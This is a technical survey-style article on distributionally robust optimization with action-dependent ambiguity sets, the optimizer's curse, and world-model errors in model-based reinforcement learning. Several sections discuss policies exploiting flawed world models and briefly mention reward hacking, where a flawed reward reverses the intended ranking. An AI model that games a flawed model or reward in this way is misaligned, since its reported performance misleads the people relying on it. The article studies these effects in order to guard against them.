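# Decision-dependent ambiguity sets: robust optimization when actions lead into unfamiliar states

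## Distributionally robust optimization and sets that depend on the action

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method for choosing an action when the probabilities of its outcomes are uncertain. It uses a set of probability distributions, called the ambiguity set, instead of a single estimate. For each action, it finds the highest expected loss under any distribution in the set, then selects the action for which this loss is lowest. Most work on DRO uses the same ambiguity set for every action. A decision-dependent ambiguity set varies with the action. It can shift because the action changes the probabilities, and it can widen because the action leads into conditions that the available data barely cover.

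"Ambiguity" here is a technical term from economics. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), traces it back at least to 1921, when Keynes and Knight distinguished outcomes with known probabilities from outcomes whose probabilities nobody fully knows. Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment made the distinction famous. One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another holds red and blue balls in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, even though the second may offer equal or better odds. DRO expresses this kind of preference as a mathematical rule.

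### From expected cost to worst-case cost

Let x be the action (or decision), ξ whatever is still uncertain when the planner chooses, and h(x, ξ) the resulting loss. If the planner knew the distribution P of ξ, it could pick the x with the lowest expected loss, E_P[h(x, ξ)]. In practice, the planner has a world model, a learned or built model that predicts the probabilities of outcomes for each action. The model's best estimate of the outcome distribution is called the nominal distribution. The simplest version is the empirical distribution, which gives every recorded observation equal weight.

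Suppose a firm must send a load by road or by rail. Its records show that the road is clear on 90% of days and closed on the other 10%, when the load arrives 10 hours late. Each hour of delay costs 1 unit. Rail is never late, but it costs 2 units more than road transport without delays. Under the nominal distribution, which comes from the firm's records, road delays cost 1 unit on average, less than the extra 2 units for rail, so the firm should use the road. If the road actually closed on 30% of days, delays would cost 3 units on average, and rail would be the better choice.

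DRO builds this worry into the problem itself:

min over x, max over P in the ambiguity set, of E_P[h(x, ξ)].

The inner maximum is the worst-case cost of the action x. In the example, an ambiguity set ranging from 90/10 to 70/30 gives the road a worst-case cost of 3 and rail a worst-case cost of 2, so the recommendation changes to rail.

The case for solving this harder problem rests on containment, which means that the true distribution lies in the ambiguity set. With containment, the true expected cost of the chosen action cannot exceed its worst-case cost; without it, there is no such guarantee. Enlarging the set makes containment easier to achieve but the recommendations more conservative. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe the two extremes. The problem becomes ordinary stochastic optimization when the set holds only the true distribution,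 and robust optimization, which ignores probabilities and plans for the worst outcome, when it holds every distribution on the possible outcomes.

Histories of distributionally robust optimization usually start with a 1958 paper by Herbert Scarf on the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order stock before knowing the demand. Scarf assumed that the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand, and looked for the order that does best under the worst distribution with those two numbers. Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share the same mean and variance, so a set defined by these two numbers also includes implausible distributions that ample data would rule out. Since about 2013, many researchers have preferred to use all distributions within a given distance of the nominal one. This distance, the radius of the set, can shrink towards zero as data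 accumulate.

### Three distances between distributions

A radius is meaningful only once we choose how to measure the distance between distributions. Three measures are common in the literature, and we can illustrate them with the two delay distributions, 90/10 and 70/30 over 0 and 10 hours.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If a load has probability 0.1 of being late under one distribution and 0.3 under the other, and no event's probability differs by more, the distance is 0.2.

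The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Kuhn and colleagues compare it to reshaping one pile of sand into another with the least work. Here 0.2 of the mass has to move from 0 hours to 10 hours, so the distance is 0.2 × 10 = 2 hours. Unlike total variation, it has units, and it would double if the delay were 20 hours.

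The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is an average log-ratio of probabilities. With the 70/30 distribution as the candidate and the 90/10 distribution as the nominal one, it is

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ 0.15.

It is not strictly a distance, because swapping the two distributions changes the value to about 0.12. The order used above, with the candidate first and the nominal distribution second, is the convention in the survey by Kuhn and colleagues.

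In this example, a set of radius 0.2 in total variation, 2 in Wasserstein distance or just over 0.15 in KL divergence gives the road the same worst-case cost, about 3. The results differ once the planner allows for something that has never happened. Suppose a landslide could close the road for 100 hours, but the records contain no landslide. Within a total variation radius of 0.2, a distribution can shift 0.2 of its mass from 0 to 100 hours, which raises the worst-case cost from 3 to 21. The Wasserstein set of radius 2 also allows landslides, but it can shift a probability of only 0.02 that far, so the worst-case cost stays at 3. A KL set of any finite radius excludes landslides, because the divergence is infinite whenever a candidate distribution gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the nominal distribution. (Kuhn and colleagues note that most of the literature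 excludes such outcomes from total variation sets too.) This is a serious limitation for a planner who worries about unfamiliar conditions, since the records are most likely to have missed something there.

### Chance constraints and Lipschitz constants

Preventing a bad event often matters more than controlling average cost, as when the load is medicine that spoils after 8 hours and the firm may care mostly about how often it spoils. A chance constraint requires the probability of a bad event to stay below a limit α. It fits into the same framework because a probability is the expected value of a quantity that equals 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not. In the robust version, the limit must hold under every distribution in the ambiguity set. With α = 0.15, the road meets the constraint under the nominal distribution, where the load spoils with probability 0.10, but fails it over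 a total variation set of radius 0.2, where that probability can reach 0.30.

The other tool is the Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how fast a quantity changes per unit change of its input. If an hour of delay costs one unit, the cost has a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to the delay; at three units an hour, the constant is 3. Its use comes from a duality theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, which implies that the expected costs under two distributions differ by at most the Lipschitz constant of the cost times the Wasserstein distance between them. Over a Wasserstein set of radius r, then,

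worst-case cost ≤ nominal cost + (Lipschitz constant) × r.

For the road, the bound is 1 + 1 × 2 = 3, which happens to be exact. The bound applies only if the cost has no jumps. A flat penalty charged once the delay passes 8 hours has no finite Lipschitz constant when delays can take any value, and the 0-or-1 quantity inside a chance constraint jumps in the same way.

### Two reasons to let the set depend on the action

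In the example so far the firm's choice has no effect on the road, and one set of distributions serves for every action. The decision-dependent problem replaces that set with a set P(x) for each action:

min over x, max over P in P(x), of E_P[h(x, ξ)].

Here P denotes a single distribution, and P(x) denotes the set of distributions for decision x. The set's centre, radius or shape may vary with x. When actions are taken in sequence, there is a set for each state s and each action a taken in it. There are two kinds of reasons for this small change to the formula, and they are easy to confuse because both use the same notation.

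One reason to let the ambiguity set depend on the action is that the action can change the distribution of outcomes. A shop that raises a price sells less, so the distribution of demand is different at 10 euros and at 15. Operations researchers call this endogenous uncertainty. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (Luo and Mehrotra, 2018) starts from this case, with a newsvendor whose demand depends on the selling price. *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2026) extends the example to several products, where raising the price of one lowers its average demand and can raise the demand for its substitutes. It also considers a facility location problem in which opening a site changes how much nearby customers want to buy. In engineering, the design of a structure affects the probability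 that it fails.

The other reason is that we know more about the effects of some actions than of others. Suppose the shop has sold at 8, 9 and 10 euros for years and has never tried 15. It has no record of what customers do at 15 euros, so any estimate is an extrapolation, even if customers are no more erratic at that price than at 10. Uncertainty that comes from a lack of data, rather than from randomness in the world, is called epistemic uncertainty. It depends on data coverage, which is how well the recorded data represent the states and actions in question.

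Imagining unlimited records at every price helps tell the two apart. Demand would still fall as the price rose, so the centre of P(x) would still move with x. But the radius could shrink to zero everywhere, because the ignorance would be gone.

Suppose the delivery firm can choose between rail and two roads that differ only in how well the firm knows them. It has driven the first road 1,000 times and arrived late 100 times, and it has driven the second 10 times and arrived late once. The nominal distribution is therefore 90/10 for both. Suppose also, for illustration, that the right total variation radius is 0.02 for the first road and 0.2 for the second. The worst-case costs are then 1.2 for the familiar road, 3 for the unfamiliar one and 2 for rail, so the firm takes the familiar road. No single radius gives this ranking. At 0.2, both roads cost 3, and the firm gives up a good road for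 rail. At 0.02, both cost 1.2, and the firm has no reason to prefer the road it has driven 1,000 times to the one it has driven 10 times.

Real problems often combine the two. Qu, Jia and You (2025), in *Decision-Dependent Distributionally Robust Optimization with Application to Dynamic Pricing*, study problems such as pricing at charging stations for electric cars, where demand responds to the price and data exist only for prices that the operator has already charged. They estimate demand at other prices by interpolating between the recorded ones, so the centre of the set moves with the price. The radius is the sum of one term that reflects how few observations there are at each recorded price and another that reflects the gaps between recorded prices. The gap term depends on a Lipschitz assumption that a change in price may shift the true distribution of demand, in Wasserstein distance,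 by no more than a fixed constant times that change. Given this and some milder conditions, they prove that the set contains the true distribution at all prices at once with a probability that the planner sets in advance. However, their radius is a single number for the whole price range, determined by the widest gap, so a price with thousands of observations has the same safety margin as a price far from any recorded one.

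### Where the idea came from

Early work in operations research mainly studied actions that change the world. Luo and Mehrotra trace optimization under decision-dependent probabilities to work by Jonsbråten and colleagues in 1998, which led to a method for choosing and ordering exploratory oil wells. That work assumed the probabilities were known for each decision. Ambiguity sets that depend on the decision had appeared by 2015, in *Quantitative Stability Analysis for Distributionally Robust Optimization With Moment Constraints*. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2015) explained there that a decision can affect the likelihood of later events. Royset and Wets (2017) developed a general mathematical theory in *Variational Theory for Optimization under Stochastic Ambiguity*. The subject became a recognizable line of research in 2018, with Luo and Mehrotra's paper and *Distributionally Robust Optimization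 with Decision-Dependent Ambiguity Set* by Noyan, Rudolf and Lejeune (2018), whose intended applications were machine scheduling and humanitarian logistics.

Missing knowledge, the main subject from here on, became prominent later in this literature, though early formulas could already account for it. Luo and Mehrotra had already let the radius vary with the decision. *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) still calls a decision-dependent radius "a new framework", and defines a Wasserstein set around the empirical distribution with radius θ(x). Its reformulation holds for any positive function θ, so a planner who wants the set to widen where data are scarce still has to decide how fast θ should grow, and on what evidence.

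## Why an optimizer is drawn to actions its model predicts badly

An optimizer that relies on its world model picks the action with the best predicted outcome. On average, that action turns out worse than predicted, even if the model's prediction for each action is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this effect for decisions that rank options by estimated value. The effect is stronger when the model predicts the outcomes of some actions less accurately than others.

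### The lowest of many noisy predictions

Suppose 100 actions all have a true cost of 0, and the model predicts each cost with an independent, normally distributed error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The optimizer chooses the action with the lowest predicted cost. That prediction is about −2.5 on average, but the action's true cost is still 0, so the model underestimates the cost of the chosen action by about 2.5 on average.

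The result needs neither normal errors nor equal true costs. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof, which translates into costs as follows. Let a be the chosen action and b the one that is truly best. The true cost of a is at least that of b, and its predicted cost is at most that of b. Therefore

true(a) − predicted(a) ≥ true(b) − predicted(b).

If the predictions are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, because b does not depend on the errors. The left-hand side, which is the planner's disappointment, therefore averages zero or more.

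The expected disappointment depends on the options. Smith and Winkler put it at 0.85 standard deviations of the error for three equally good options and 1.54 for ten. It shrinks when the options' true values differ. For three options, it is 0.54 when those values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. These two figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction; the original article gave 0.22 and 0.05, which greatly understated the problem. Positively correlated errors also weaken the effect, since an error that lowers every prediction equally gives no action an advantage.

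### Unequal errors and larger searches

Now suppose that 90 of the 100 actions are familiar, with prediction errors of standard deviation 1, and 10 are unfamiliar, with errors of standard deviation 3. All true costs are still 0. The lowest prediction now belongs to an unfamiliar action about 89% of the time. The model underestimates the costs of familiar and unfamiliar actions equally often, but its underestimates tend to be larger for unfamiliar ones. Its overestimates for unfamiliar actions are just as large, but they do no harm because the optimizer never picks an action whose cost is overestimated.

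This gets worse as the list of actions grows. In the table, the share of unfamiliar actions is always one in ten, and only the number of actions changes.

| Actions | Average lowest prediction, all errors of deviation 1 | Average lowest prediction, one action in ten of deviation 3 | Chance of picking an unfamiliar action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | −1.5 | −2.1 | 31% |
| 100 | −2.5 | −4.7 | 89% |
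| 1,000 | −3.2 | −7.5 | over 99.9% |

So far every action has had the same true cost, so the planner's overoptimistic prediction has not led to a worse result. Suppose instead that each unfamiliar action truly costs 1 unit more than a familiar one. The optimizer still picks an unfamiliar action about 73% of the time when it has 100 actions to choose from, and more than 99% of the time when it has 1,000. Searching more actions therefore makes the result worse on average.

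Smith and Winkler remedy this by mixing each prediction with a prior estimate, giving noisier predictions less weight. If the planner believes beforehand that true costs scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, Bayes' rule halves the prediction for a familiar action and cuts the prediction for an unfamiliar one to a tenth. A predicted cost of −4.7 for an unfamiliar action becomes −0.47, so the planner prefers a familiar action whose predicted cost goes from −2.5 to −1.25. With the right prior, this removes the curse entirely. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply these probabilities, which are hardest to justify where data are scarce. An ambiguity set with an action-dependent radius requires only a limit on how wrong each prediction may be, with wider limits for unfamiliar actions.

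### From a list of actions to a world model

When actions are taken in sequence, the optimizer chooses among policies, which are rules that assign an action (or probabilities of actions) to every state. A problem with 10 states and 4 actions already has 4^10 deterministic policies, just over a million. Many of them pass through the same states, so their errors are far from independent, and the table above can't be used to estimate the disappointment for a million options. But the selection works in the same way. A policy can look good in the model because it is good, or because it passes through a transition that the model gets wrong.

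In reinforcement learning, agents learn policies that earn high reward, which is cost with the sign reversed. Researchers in this field call the second case model exploitation. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates it with a maze in which one simulated route goes through a wall and reaches the goal in 3 steps instead of 7.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, give the idea a precise definition. A transition model T states the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. Write J_T(π) for the expected total reward of policy π under T. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

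J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

If T is the world model and T′ is reality, the planner prefers π when it should prefer π′. The definition depends only on how the model ranks policies, regardless of the size of its errors. A model that overstates the value of every policy by the same amount is harmless in this sense, and even quite distorted models can be. In one example, mixing 30% uniform noise into the true transition probabilities leaves the ranking unchanged within a family of policies that differ in a single probability.

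On large policy sets, however, two transition models either rank all policies identically or reverse at least one pair, provided that each model rates some policies above others. The main theorem proves this for any set that contains an open subset, which is roughly a policy that gives every action a positive probability, together with all policies that differ from it slightly. The proof compares the directions in which a small change of policy raises its value under each model. If the directions differ anywhere in the open subset, some small change improves the policy under one model and worsens it under the other, so the models rank the original and changed policies in opposite orders. If the directions agree throughout the subset, the smoothness of the value function implies that the models rank all policies identically. The result also holds among policies within any fixed margin of the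 best one, which is where an optimizer ends up.

Restricting the planner to a finite list of policies helps with the related problem of reward hacking, in which a flawed reward function reverses the ranking given by the intended one. Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that on a finite list, apart from a degenerate case, every reward function has a substitute that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves by counterexample that there is no such guarantee for transition models. The example has two states and three policies: one earns the full reward in both states, one never earns anything, and one earns the reward in only one state. Every possible transition model ranks these policies the same way, so exploitation cannot happen, but there is also no model that ranks them differently without reversing a pair. The conditions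 that would guarantee such a model for finite lists remain an open question.

### The safe horizon

Small reversals may not matter, so the same paper also asks when large ones are impossible. Call two models ε-exploitable if they prefer opposite policies and each does so by more than ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let a discount factor γ reduce a reward t steps ahead to γ^t of its size. The effective horizon is then 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the two models' predictions of the next state, taken over all states and actions. Theorem 2 defines the safe horizon

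H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

and guarantees that no reversal larger than ε exists, on any set of policies, as long as the effective horizon is at most H.

The derivation is short. Write h for the effective horizon. By a 2024 result of Lobel and Parr, the value of any policy differs between the two models by at most

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

If the two models rank the policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε, then the gaps between the models' values for each policy must add up to more than 2ε. Each gap is at most B, so this cannot happen when B ≤ ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the formula.

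With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. A policy can earn at most 11 over that horizon, so the tolerated reversal is about 9% of the maximum. Extending the horizon to 101 steps requires a model a hundred times as accurate, with δ = 0.0001. A simpler rule from the paper is that a horizon below √(ε/δ) is always safe.

The bound is also tight, as an example with two states shows. One state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other is a dead end with no reward. Under one model, the first action is safe and the second leads to the dead end with probability δ. Under the other model, the actions are swapped. With δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 11 steps, the safe action is worth 11 under each model and the other action is worth 10, so the reversal is exactly 1.

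Because δ is a maximum over all states and actions, one badly modelled action determines it. If the model errs by at most 0.001 everywhere, the safe horizon for ε = 1 is about 33 steps. A single action with an error of 0.5 reduces it to 2.4, even if no sensible policy would take that action. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) uses a more local bound. It measures exploitation by how far the predicted return exceeds the real one, and its limit on this excess depends on the largest model error in the region where the agent uses the model.

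Neither of the theorems in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that exploitation is large in practice. A reversed pair may differ by a negligible amount, and the safe horizon describes the worst case that a given error permits. The theorems also do not establish whether reversals occur mostly in unfamiliar states, and answering either question requires measurements.

### Measured gaps between predicted and real results

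The most detailed recent case is *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026), which trained a policy for a team of five video game heroes entirely inside a learned model of the game and then tested it in the real game. Without safeguards, two training runs climbed to about 30 wins in 60 real games and then repeatedly fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. The model's predicted reward barely tracked this collapse, with a correlation of 0.23 with real wins. The model gave too much reward for safe play, which, combined with a penalty for dying, made it look better to stop fighting.

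Kieto also measured the model's errors. The model predicted the right number of destroyed towers on the games it had learned from, but 1.79 times the real number on 100 new games played by the final policy. On the new games, its forecasts of health after 200 game steps were also worse than assuming that nothing changes. Retraining on the policy's own games reduced the ratio to 1.16. In a controlled comparison, policies that learned in the retrained model won 58.2% of their games, against 49.0% for those that learned in the old one. The 1.79 ratio mainly measures how badly a model can predict once a policy leaves the model's training data. It is not a pure measure of exploitation, because the final policy had trained in later versions of the model and was not optimizing against that one. The study covers only one game and one opponent, and it did not repeat the main training runs with other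 random seeds.

Robotics shows a similar pattern. *GroundedDream* (2026) takes one robot policy at several stages of training and compares its success rates in world models with those in a conventional simulator, which stands in for reality. Two of the world models systematically overestimated success, most of all for the weaker policies, so good and bad policies looked more alike than they were. A model trained mainly on successful demonstrations has little data on what happens when a robot fumbles, and weaker policies fumble more often.

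The gap between predicted and actual returns is not always large. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, over three seeds with ten episodes each. The paper suggests this is because the method looks only a few steps ahead and replans after every step. That fits the safe-horizon result, but one task is not enough to tell whether the gap was small because of the short horizon or because the model was accurate.

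### Whether errors concentrate far from the data

Training reduces a model's average error on recorded states but doesn't limit its error elsewhere. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) derives how actions push the predicted state away from the recorded data, and how the error then grows and compounds from step to step.

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested the connection between distance from the training data and prediction error on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They had a model trained on 100 recorded episodes predict ten steps ahead, and scored each predicted stretch of movement by its distance from the nearest recorded ones. This distance correlated at 0.94 with the prediction error, compared with 0.31 for the disagreement among several models trained on the same data.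 The 0.94 probably overstates how well distance predicts error, because both rise with every predicted step, so some of the correlation may reflect only how far ahead the model was predicting.

*RENEW* states that exploitation concentrates in practice where epistemic uncertainty is high, but it relies on two papers from 2020 for this claim. Its own maps of a 10 × 10 maze show the model's errors in the same areas as its uncertainty, but they don't show how strongly a planner would seek out those errors.

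*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares agents that collect their own data with agents that learn only from another agent's records, across 31 tasks. All of them trained their policies inside a learned world model. In a maze task, the agent that collected its own data succeeded along a route whose places appeared a median of 650 times in the data. The two agents that learned from its records failed, on routes with medians of 54.5 and 37. In the tasks where the researchers compared value estimates with real returns, the estimates of agents trained only on records were consistently high for episodes that went badly. Adding about 10% of data from these agents' own behaviour often restored their performance.

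In the same experiments, the agents that failed the maze turned in the wrong direction while they were still in familiar places, where the model's error was low. Chen and colleagues attribute this to policies that had learned from faulty predictions during training. If so, an agent can take a wrong turn in a familiar state because it overestimates the value of the unfamiliar states beyond it, and a planner that becomes cautious only after reaching those states is too late. On some tasks, agents trained in the successful agent's own world model still did markedly worse than that agent, so model error was not the only cause.

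## What can vary with the action: centre, radius and distance

A distance-based ambiguity set contains the distributions that lie within a given radius of a nominal distribution, its centre, as measured by a chosen distance. The centre, radius and distance can each depend on the action. Such dependence does not automatically make the planner more careful where data are scarce, and some published sets make the planner less careful there.

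### Moving the centre

Noyan, Rudolf and Lejeune (2022), in *Distributionally robust optimization under a decision-dependent ambiguity set*, use balls, each containing all distributions within a given radius of a centre that depends on the decision. A preprint of the paper applies this to machine scheduling when the planner can also control how long the jobs take. Speeding up a job changes the distribution of its finishing time, which moves the centre of the ball, but the radius stays the same for every decision.

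One way to get a moving centre from data is to fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the decision, then add the regression's past errors to each new prediction. Suppose a shop's regression has past errors of −5, 0 and +5, and predicts a demand of 100 at a price of 9 euros and 40 at 15 euros. The nominal distribution then gives equal weight to 95, 100 and 105 at 9 euros, and to 35, 40 and 45 at 15 euros. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Multimodal Decision-Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2024) suggests this construction for problems with several modes, such as a normal market and a recession. Each mode has its own regression and its own Wasserstein radius, but within a mode the radius is the same at every decision. The set at 15 euros is therefore no wider than the set at 9 euros, even if the shop has plenty of data at 9 euros and has never charged 15.

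The radius should depend on how far the nominal distribution could be from the true one. Bomze and colleagues prove in *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* that the means of the distributions in a Wasserstein ball of radius r are exactly the points within r of the nominal mean. So if a regression misses the true mean demand at a price of 15 euros by 20 units, the ball at that price must have a radius of at least 20 to contain the true distribution, even if a radius of 2 is enough at 9 euros.

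### Five types of set

Luo and Mehrotra give decision-dependent versions of five common ambiguity sets.

| Type of set | What it limits | What can depend on x |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenario and moment bounds | The probability of each scenario, and averages such as the mean | The lower and upper limits |
| Mean and covariance | The distance of the mean from a reference mean, and the spread around it | The reference mean and covariance, and both limits |
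| Wasserstein | The Wasserstein distance from a fixed nominal distribution | The radius |
| φ-divergence (a family that includes KL) | The divergence from a fixed nominal distribution | The radius |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | The largest gap between the cumulative probabilities of the candidate and those of a fixed nominal distribution | The radius |

The second type has no single radius, but it can express missing knowledge just as well. For a one-dimensional outcome with reference mean μ(x) and reference standard deviation σ(x), the mean m of a candidate distribution must satisfy

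(m − μ(x))² / σ(x)² ≤ α(x),

and the candidate's average squared distance from μ(x) must be at most β(x)σ(x)². The first condition lets the mean differ from μ(x) by up to √α(x) × σ(x). With σ = 20, setting α to 0.01 at 9 euros allows an error of 2 units of demand, and setting it to 1 at 15 euros allows an error of 20. Luo and Mehrotra mention the special case in which the reference moments stay fixed and only the two limits vary, so that the set reflects how well the planner can estimate the moments at each decision.

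Other moment-based sets change mainly with the predicted effect of the decision. *Multistage Distributionally Robust Mixed-Integer Programming with Decision-Dependent Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (Yu and Shen, 2020) studies problems with several stages, where earlier decisions affect later probabilities. One of its sets bounds the first and second moments, and another requires the mean and covariance to match the empirical ones exactly. An exact match gives no protection if the cost is linear in the outcome, because the expected cost then depends only on the mean, which is the same throughout the set. It can still give protection if the cost is nonlinear.

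In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Polyhedral Ambiguity*, Rahimian and Mehrotra describe a set that allows the mean to differ from its predicted value by a fixed percentage. With a tolerance of 10%, a predicted mean demand of 100 at 9 euros gives a range of 90 to 110, and a prediction of 40 at 15 euros gives a range of 36 to 44. The set is narrower at 15 euros, the price that the shop has never tried. That may be reasonable for modelling how demand responds to price if the percentage error is constant, but it is a poor way to represent ignorance.

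### The radius as a penalty

The Lipschitz bound for Wasserstein balls, from the first section, also shows what a varying radius does to the choice of action. Fix an action x. Let ε(x) be the radius of its ball, and let L(x) be the Lipschitz constant of its cost with respect to the outcome. For any distribution Q in the ball, there is a way to rearrange the nominal distribution into Q that moves probability mass by an average distance of at most ε(x). Mass that moves a distance d changes in cost by at most L(x) × d. Averaging over all the mass gives

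worst-case cost of x ≤ nominal cost of x + L(x) × ε(x).

The action stays fixed throughout the argument, so it makes no difference that the radius varies from one action to the next.

The two sides are equal if probability mass can always move in a direction in which the cost rises at its full rate L(x). This holds when the cost is linear in the outcome and outcomes can take any value. Bomze and colleagues give a short proof for this case and show that, with the Euclidean distance, shifting every outcome of the nominal distribution by the same amount gives a worst-case distribution. When outcomes have a limit, the bound can be too high. For example, if a delay costs 1 unit an hour and cannot exceed 10 hours, the worst-case cost is at most 10 units, but a nominal cost of 1 unit and a radius of 12 hours give a bound of 13.

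Where equality holds, the robust planner minimizes the nominal cost plus a penalty, L(x) × ε(x). L(x) measures how much the cost of action x depends on the uncertain outcome, and ε(x) measures how uncertain the planner is about that outcome. If both are the same for every action, the penalty is constant, so the planner reports a higher cost but makes the same choice as it would without the penalty, even if that choice results from an overoptimistic prediction.

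A fixed radius can still change the choice when the actions differ in sensitivity. In the delivery example, the robust planner switches to rail because a radius of 2 hours adds 2 units to the cost of the road and nothing to the cost of rail.

### A fixed radius that matters, and a varying one that doesn't

The two factors are easy to separate in the quadratic problem that Bomze and colleagues study. A planner divides a total of 1 among n options, with shares x₁, …, xₙ, to minimize xᵀQx, where Q is a matrix of uncertain coefficients. In a portfolio, Q may describe how the returns on the assets vary together. For a given x, the cost is linear in Q, so the penalty formula is exact. If the distance between matrices is measured by the Frobenius norm, which is the Euclidean norm of all the entries, L(x) equals the sum of the squared shares. This sum is 1 when everything goes into one option and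 1/n when the planner splits the total equally.

With a fixed radius θ, the worst-case cost is the nominal cost plus θ times the sum of squared shares. This penalty varies with the decision even though the radius doesn't, and it is smallest when the total is split equally. Suppose there are two options, and the nominal cost is 1.0 for putting everything into the first and 1.2 for an equal split. With θ = 1, the worst-case costs are 2.0 and 1.7, so the equal split is the robust choice.

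Now let the radius vary, with θ(x) = γ divided by the sum of squared shares, for some constant γ. The sum cancels, so the penalty is γ for every decision. With γ = 1, the worst-case costs are 2.0 and 2.2, and the planner again prefers to put everything into the first option. Bomze and colleagues note that this choice of radius returns the problem to the nominal one "plus a constant shift". In this problem, the shift is constant because the radius depends on the decision, whereas a fixed radius changes the ranking.

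The choice of distance also affects the decision. Bomze and colleagues also solve the problem with the maximum norm, which measures the distance between two matrices by their largest difference in any entry (after scaling the off-diagonal entries by √2). A fixed radius θ then adds about 0.71θ to the cost, plus only 0.29θ times the sum of squared shares. In the two-option example with θ = 1, the single option costs 2.00 and the equal split costs 2.05. The single option therefore remains the better choice, although the same radius changed the decision under the Frobenius norm.

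Their third choice of radius is meant for decisions that look "too good" to be true. It sets θ(x) = γ / (xᵀQ̄x), where Q̄ is the average of the observed matrices, so the set widens as the predicted cost falls. This addresses the optimizer's curse directly but crudely. If γ = 1 and each decision puts everything into one option, a predicted cost of 0.5 becomes a worst-case cost of 0.5 + 1/0.5 = 2.5, while a predicted cost of 1 becomes 2. The planner therefore rejects the option with the lower predicted cost, even if thousands of observations support that prediction, because the radius depends on the predicted cost and not on the amount of evidence behind it.

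Bomze and colleagues tested this radius by searching small random graphs for the heaviest clique, a group of points that are all connected to one another. With γ at 0.01 or below, the solutions were cliques. As γ rose to 0.5, the solutions grew to include nearly the whole graph, and only about 30% of the pairs of points in them were connected. At that level, the penalty, which rewards spreading, outweighed the structure that the planner was looking for.

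### A radius that follows sensitivity

Fonseca and Junca (2023), in *Decision-dependent Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, let both the centre and the radius depend on the decision x. Their ball contains distributions of the cost rather than of the outcome that causes it. The centre is the distribution of costs that the recorded outcomes would have produced under x, so it can change with x even when x does not affect the outcomes. In their portfolio example, an investor's weights determine the return on the portfolio but do not affect the return on any asset.

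The radius is ε × γₓ, where ε is fixed and γₓ is the Lipschitz constant, called L(x) above. The worst-case cost follows the penalty formula, nominal cost plus ε × γₓ, but is capped at the highest cost that x can produce. If the delivery firm signs a contract that triples the charge for each late hour, the radius triples. If an hour's delay costs the same on both roads, their radii are equal, even if the firm has driven one 1,000 times and the other only 10 times. To account for unfamiliarity, a planner would have to make ε depend on x.

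### An optimizer at the edge of its data

Suppose a machine has a setting x between 0 and 10, and the firm has data only for settings from 0 to 4. In that range the cost falls by 1 unit for each step, and the model extends the trend, so the predicted cost is 10 − x all the way to 10. Treat the cost itself as the uncertain outcome, so that L = 1, and assume that it has no upper limit, so that the penalty formula is exact. Let the radius be

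ε(x) = 0.5 + k × max(0, x − 4).

It is 0.5 wherever there are data, and beyond them it grows by k per step.

| k | Worst-case cost at x = 4 | At x = 7 | At x = 10 | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | any setting from 4 to 10 |
| 1.5 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 4 |

With k = 0.5, the set at x = 10 is seven times as wide as the set at x = 4, but the optimizer still chooses x = 10 because each unit step beyond the data adds half a unit of penalty and lowers the predicted cost by one unit. The optimizer stays within the data only if the penalty grows faster than the predicted cost falls, which here means L × k > 1. The constant term in the radius, also 0.5, does not affect the choice.

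This makes it hard to pick k without looking at the model's predictions. If the model predicted a gain of 2 units per step instead of 1, a slope of 1.5 would no longer be enough, even though the firm would know no more about the untried settings. So if an error makes the model more optimistic, the radius must grow faster to counter it.

A radius that grows quadratically beyond the data can give a compromise. With ε(x) = 0.5 + 0.25 × (x − 4)² there, the penalty at first grows more slowly than the predicted cost falls, and the two rates become equal at x = 6. The optimizer therefore chooses x = 6, two steps past the data, at a worst-case cost of 5.5.

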